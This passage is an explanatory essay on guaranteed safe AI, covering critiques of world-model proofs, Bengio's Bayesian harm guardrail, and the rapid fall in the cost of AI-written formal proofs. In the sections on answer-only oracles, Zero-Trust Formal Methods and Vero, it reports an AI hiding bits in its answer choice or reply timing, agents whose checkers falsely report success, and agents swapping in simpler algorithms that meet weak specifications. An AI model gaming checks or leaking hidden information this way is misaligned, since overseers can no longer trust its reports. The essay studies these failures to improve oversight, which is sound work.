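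Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They didn't prove that the landing would succeed, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

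*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a rough model can still support a guarantee, as long as it never understates the danger. For example, a model that only puts a component's temperature below 50 degrees is imprecise, but a proof can rely on it if the temperature always stays below that limit. Seshia and colleagues doubted that such loose modelling would work for a car in rush-hour traffic.

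Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that can beat most human players. Google DeepMind trained it in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error. The robot's success shows that a simple model can be good enough for winning at table tennis, but it doesn't show that such a model can support a safety proof.

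Dickson also thought the programme's supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't rely on this, since the specification can allow some probability of harm. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but a weaker one of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about making sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

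Designers can also use a run-time monitor to look for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was at the workshop where work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* began, likes this idea but says it would be pointless if designers had a real guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for that. In early 2025 he also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, a complaint that is harder to answer. Another participant replied that the paper had been out for less than a year and that several projects already had funding.

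### What was the DNA synthesiser supposed to prove?

Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects for years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was at the limit of what was possible.

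The supporters who replied to him had easier properties in mind.

| Property to prove | What the world model must describe | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| This sequence will never harm anyone (Dickson) | Human bodies, and everything people might do with the DNA | Very little |
| This virus can't enter a human cell (Ammann) | How each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells | Harm that doesn't involve a virus entering human cells |
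| This machine makes only sequences on an approved list (Omohundro) | The machine and the ways someone might tamper with it | Whether the sequences on the list are safe |

Ammann's version models a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of the whole body. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds of surface protein, there are 50,000 pairs to check. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious filter. But it would also accept a virus that kills wheat, and it doesn't cover bacteria that release a poison.

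Omohundro's version needs hardly any biology. A safety board decides which sequences are acceptable, and the machine refuses all others. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software follows this rule, but the guarantee would also depend on tamper-proof hardware. The board would still have to consider what someone could make by joining several approved sequences.

Omohundro said in 2025 that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" a system that works out which sequences are safe, but their 2023 paper describes design software that would release only designs "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that can't make certain known pathogens, but they also propose an AI that verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". So Dickson was attacking a claim that supporters had made, and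 his argument works against that claim but not against the approved list.

Dalrymple and colleagues replied more generally to worries about complexity, arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the system might choose, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be human-readable.

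People are the hardest thing to model. Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and recommends it for systems like electrical grids and supply chains. This frustrates Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann answers that securing enough infrastructure would make it much harder for a rogue AI or a terrorist to do large-scale damage. That would be valuable, but it is a less ambitious goal than controlling AGI.

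One way to limit an AI's influence on people without modelling their minds is to let it answer only questions that have exactly one correct answer, and to require it to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, so it can send at most one bit of information of its own choosing per question. A request for a bridge design doesn't qualify, because many designs would be acceptable. If 1,024 designs are acceptable, the AI can hide up to 10 bits in its choice. The AI might also send information through the time it takes to reply, as one commenter on Ammann's article pointed out, so the system would have to hide the reply time too.

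### Measurements, time and the right machine

Dickson's third objection is that nobody can measure the starting state of a complex system well enough. A Google project took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions need exact measurements. For example, suppose the cart's sensor reads a distance of 11 cells but may be wrong by up to 2. The true distance is then at least 9, so the controller can safely use 9 for d in the inequality d ≥ v(v−1)/2. This lowers the highest safe speed from 5 to 4, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

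This works because an error in the cart's position doesn't grow, but in some systems errors do. If an error of 1 millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, and a model that allows for it gives almost no information about the system. Ammann excludes such chaotic systems, along with those that depend heavily on what particular individuals do. So the third objection limits which systems the method can work for, but doesn't defeat it for the rest.

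The fourth objection is that AI will help too late. Dickson agreed that AI would get better at finding proofs, but he saw little sign that it could build the models and specifications. He expected this to take a superintelligence, and by then the danger would already have arrived. Ammann expects narrower AI tools to help much sooner, by drafting parts of a model and generating surprising examples that reveal mistakes, while people check the results.

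This seems right for engineered systems whose rules people already know. When nobody knows the rules, an AI can propose a hypothesis, for example about how a protein behaves, but someone usually has to test it in a laboratory, and faster proofs don't speed up the testing.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. A buyer can check the logic of a proof but can't inspect every transistor, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the machine at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device. These require the device to keep its keys secret, so they rely on tamper-resistant hardware, which customers would have to trust or inspect.

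### Weighing many world models at run time

A different approach is to keep many world models and check each action just before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee should listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. A majority vote could outvote the member who is right and approve a disastrous action. Always listening to the most worried member would be safe, but it would let members with absurd theories veto actions.

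In the mathematics, each theory has a probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data come in. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 2.8 per cent. If C is true, the real chance is 20 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues give two ways to choose the cautious theory. The simpler one assumes that observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution, and picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, which here is C. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. If another theory still has a larger product, it must predict more harm than the true theory, so its estimate is a safe upper limit on the harm. The theorem doesn't give how much data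 is needed.

The second method does not assume independent samples, an assumption that fails whenever an agent's actions affect what it sees. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept. With α at 0.05, the method keeps A, B and C and gives a limit of 20 per cent. Lowering α to 0.005 adds D and raises the limit to 90 per cent.

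Bengio and colleagues proved that this limit holds at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (the true theory's starting probability)

This holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value, so the theory stays on the list if α is no higher than that. If the true theory started at 10 per cent, setting α to 0.005 makes the guarantee hold with a probability of about 95 per cent.

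This guarantee covers the whole run, unlike BoMAI's, which begins at some unknown time. But it has the same weakness as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, on which it builds. The true theory would start with a tiny probability for anything like the real world, so α would have to be tiny too. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out would then stay on the list, and at least one would probably predict disaster.

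The problem appears even in a toy experiment. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and an explosion ended the run if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the safety check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the check usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories. The theorem is correct, but the agent in this test could not be useful and have a strong guarantee at the same time.

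Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution first among six open problems. They would also need fast ways to estimate the probabilities and find the cautious theory, as well as theories that cover only part of the world. Another problem is that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, calls the main results genuine and praises Bengio and colleagues for being honest about their assumptions.

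### From a guardrail to Scientist AI

Bengio had already worried, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, about an AI that is confidently wrong about the harm its actions could cause. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build what he calls Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Scientist AI is supposed to explain and predict without having goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

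*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a safety case that addresses whether training might produce a dangerous predictor, a question the 2024 theorems left open. Its theorems limit the probability that training produces a predictor whose use, with a guardrail in place, raises the risk of a harmful event by more than a chosen amount. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions.

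The paper measures this increase in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the risk of harm is 1 per cent from doing nothing and 50 per cent from acting, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1, and the log-odds rise by about 4.6. The guardrail withholds a prediction if the estimated rise reaches its threshold. Comparing with doing nothing makes sense because no action is free of risk, but it assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. According to the paper, cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

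People decide which events count as harmful and can describe them in ordinary language. The predictor then accounts for several interpretations of the description, so that the guardrail can err on the side of caution when it is unclear what they meant.

A predictor like this could also check other AI agents' actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the benefits and harms, and separate software compares the estimates with fixed limits before allowing the installation. *AI Safety* also recommends independent checks, which would help if the predictor were wrong.

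### What test miles can show

By comparison, safety evidence for driverless cars can require very little modelling. Suppose a company's cars travel 300 million miles without a human driver and have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar roads.

That figure includes the effects of wet roads, faulty sensors and drunk drivers in other cars, whether or not anyone modelled them, whereas a proof covers only what its model allows for. But it is an average, so it gives little information about rare events. If some kind of accident never happened in the 300 million miles, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about one in 100 million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what testing shows when they write that a million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million. A car with exactly that failure rate still has a 37 per cent chance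 of driving a million miles without a failure.

They also point out that the evidence can go out of date, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. Software updates cause a similar problem, since older versions may have driven most of the miles. A proof about the software can be rechecked after every update, though the update may invalidate it.

A count of injury crashes also misses dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Several of the cars could drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction and stop without hitting anything. The count would stay the same, even though the next car might hit a worker.

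To prove beforehand that the cars never enter a closed road, engineers would have needed a model of how cones, signs and patrol cars appear to the sensors, and some limit on how often the software fails to recognise them. If the cars entered because they didn't recognise the closure, a proof about the route planner alone could have been correct without preventing this. If they recognised the closure and the planner went ahead anyway, trying to prove the planner safe would have exposed the fault before the cars were on the road.

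A proof could also have helped with unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a design for driverless cars that has a full set of rules for situations the model covers and a smaller set for everything else. Monitors check whether the model covers the current situation and switch to a backup if it doesn't. Engineers could prove that the backup takes over whenever a monitor raises an alarm. They would still need test miles to learn how often the monitors miss a situation outside the model, and what the backup should do on a freeway, where stopping is dangerous.

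### Wrong model or wrong specification

If a system causes harm despite a valid proof about the program it was running, either the model was wrong or the specification allowed the harm. These mistakes need different remedies. Muehlhauser's cryptographic cases included both.

When the model is wrong, something eventually happens that the model ruled out, as when the tank's customers took 3 units. A monitor that read the gauge would have detected this at once, though perhaps too late to refill the tank. Designers can also protect against such errors in advance by making the model allow for more possibilities, but this makes the system more cautious.

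A wrong specification is harder to notice, because everything can go exactly as predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of harm, for example, depends on a default outcome that people must choose. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a drug leaves a patient with a well-being of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another drug would have led to 0.7. The first drug caused harm if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.5, and no measurement of the patient can settle which default is right.

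Bengio's approach treats the meaning of "harm" as uncertain too, so evidence might correct a mistake in the specification. The 2024 paper describes a case where evidence can't do this. Under one theory, harm is what really happens to people, and under another, it is whatever the records show. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the right one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories on its list and can block tampering with the records, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory.

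If both theories leave something out, the data won't reveal it. For example, if the cart hits a person on the track, its distance to the wall may still change exactly as the model predicts, in which case a monitor would not intervene.

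## How far has AI lowered the cost of producing proofs?

AI agents can now prove a short program correct for about a dollar if someone has already written the specification. In 2026 they helped verify an operating-system kernel in 102 days. Verifying seL4, an earlier kernel of similar size, took about 20 person-years.

### What a proof used to cost

Klein and colleagues (2009) spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the seL4 kernel, and then about 20 proving it correct. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. The proof does not cover the assembly code or 1,200 lines of start-up code. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and research that later projects could reuse, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

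The proof shows that the C program can do only what the specification allows. Most of the labour went into invariants, as it does for the cart, but seL4 needed more than 150 of them. One is that if an object x refers to an object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, so new features took a lot of work to verify. Interrupts and better memory management took several person-months to design and build, and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

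The work did find mistakes. Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt its software, and in a later version seL4 separated the flight-critical code from a camera application running on Linux. The hackers got the source code, six weeks and full control of the Linux side. They attacked during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed to break into an unmanned Boeing helicopter with a similar design. The tests excluded physical access and assumed the hardware worked correctly.

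Few organisations could afford to copy this. Fisher and colleagues cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. They advised engineers to verify only the most critical code, and to write that code and its proof together because existing code is much harder to verify.

### Why an untrusted AI can do the proving

Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of accepting proofs from an untrusted AI relies on checking being much easier than finding. If a prover has five plausible moves at each of 30 steps, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences, but a checker only has to follow the one it receives. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one checker gets through a 2.5-million-line library of mathematics in about 100 seconds. (The kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean is the part that checks proofs.)

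Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI that often makes things up can still be useful for writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects false steps and the AI can try again. Each rejected attempt wastes some computing time, but a mistake in ordinary AI-written code may go unnoticed for years.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, by Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes a proof by Claude Opus 5.5 that a program correctly reverses the digits of a number. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of one variable to the end of another. Starting from 123, the variables go through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The model had to find an invariant, a condition that holds at every stage. It chose the condition that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer, in this case 321. It completed the proof in about two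 minutes and 150 lines, without seeing the existing human-reviewed proof, which uses nearly the same invariant.

The agent must not be able to change what it is proving. Otherwise it could weaken the theorem or add an axiom that makes it provable. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the theorem matched the original character for character and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then checked the proof again in a clean copy.

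### What agents could prove by late 2026

VeriContest is a set of 1,007 programming problems, each with a program and a specification that experts have reviewed. Its creators reported that the best model they tested, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95 per cent of the programs correct on its first attempt. In October 2026 Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for all 1,007. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

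The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt in the verification language Verus, while the later agents worked in Lean and could submit each proof up to 40 times. But Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the original Verus rules, so much of the gain seems to come from better models. Price is also no longer much of an obstacle at this scale, since GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample for about 40 cents each.

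AI has also completed all or nearly all of the proofs in other collections of short proofs. In the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao (May 2026) found that GPT-5.4 could write verified code for 95 per cent of 423 specifications. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) used code agents to prove all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

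Larger programs are harder to verify because their parts depend on each other. *Vero*, a benchmark by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can write and verify 43 whole software repositories in 90 minutes each. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. The remaining specifications tended to need a shared invariant that the agent never found. *Vero* came out in August 2026, before the models that solved VeriContest, so newer agents may do better.

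With more time, agents have verified much larger systems. The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the proof took 102 days, including the time to build its logical framework, and runs to about 1.6 million lines. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, ten times seL4's ratio. The proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, whereas the original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. xv6's developers hadn't designed it for verification, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against trying to verify such code. The 102 days are calendar time, so they can't be compared directly with seL4's person-years.

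In the largest effort so far, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as part of a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The project converted these tests into theorems that the program does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Trying to prove these theorems exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's report on the project (2026).

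In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. Agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean for the project (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). One person can now direct a project that spans software and hardware. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes going in five weeks from application code to a processor design sent for manufacture, using consumer AI subscriptions and without any human review of the proofs.

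In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's proof had been known since 1995, but converting it into a form a computer could check took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

These results matter for agent safety because filters and monitors run on ordinary software. The proof about the office agent's monitor is only a few lines long, but the monitor depends on an operating system, a mail library and a compiler. Until recently, hardly anyone could afford to verify all three.

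### What can go wrong around a proof

A small checker can have bugs too. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's own kernel. In August 2026 he published two reports on faults that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, so users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checks that consistency proof, which also assumes that set theory is consistent, so some trust is still needed, as it was with Milawa.

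More often, the mistake is in something the checker never examines. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime. The runtime is the software that supports Lean programs while they run, and the proof about zlib didn't cover it.

Agents can also produce convincing evidence for faulty work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for logic solvers' answers. In one case, the agent's validator reported complete success, although its definitions allowed a false proof. In another, the checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in the output step. An agent noticed and reported that one comparison test had passed because it had the wrong file names and compared nothing. Independent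 reviews and planted bugs exposed the faults that the agents' own tests had missed. The paper concludes that only checks the agents can't influence count as evidence.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post for mathematicians, likewise recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, but still treats such code as an important signal. About 45 per cent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but the three since retracted over a sign error did not.

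### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

This progress came so fast that it upset the plans of a programme meant to bring it about. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme.

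Under the original plan, researchers would show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped these demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which verify what the AI proposes before it takes effect.

ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's proof tools, but it cancelled the competition for this money in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to the proof tools.

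A year later this looks like a good decision. The agents that solved VeriContest used commercially available general-purpose models with no special training for the task.

The political part of the plan has gone less well. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use an equally dangerous model without one. ARIA had hoped that high-risk models might not become openly available, but it now considers that hypothesis false. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had answered Dickson's critique, took over as director. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

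Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now send data over the internet that once travelled along private wires. The firewall would be close to what HACMS did for aircraft, and Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

The programme has therefore moved from controlling powerful AI to protecting the things it might attack. Cheap proofs suit this goal because the owner of a water system can install a verified firewall without anyone else's consent. But they give AI developers no new reason to put their models behind a gatekeeper.

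### What cheaper proofs leave to people

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For some software, the specification takes little work. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, so if the proof had taken no effort, the kernel would have been a modest engineering project. The 123 libraries needed even less specification work, because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every program. But a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees also depend on a model of the processor and of Linux.

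AI can also help write specifications. In the original VeriContest tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a plain description 92 per cent of the time, but a correct specification only 48 per cent. Newer models will probably do better. But a proof checker can't check whether a specification is correct, so VeriContest compares each one with examples of right and wrong behaviour, which somebody has to supply.

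Agents will also exploit whatever a specification leaves out. In five of the *Vero* runs, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The new programs met every specification because none required speed. The only harm here was longer computing time, but an agent could drop a safety feature in the same way if the specification didn't require it.

Human provers used to notice some of these gaps. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one, roughly half of them due to design bugs. If agents do the proving, people no longer go through the system line by line. Ye and colleagues recover part of this benefit by letting agents prove that a specification is impossible to meet or that several contradict each other, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. This works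 much less well when a specification is too weak, because it is then easier to satisfy and the agent has no reason to report a problem.

Cheap proofs therefore help most where people already know what they want proved. A company could have agents re-verify its tool monitor after every update, which would have been far too expensive at what seL4's proof cost. For a general-purpose agent, people would first have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. The new thesis treats this partly as a social question and examines how the people affected could deliberate when they disagree.
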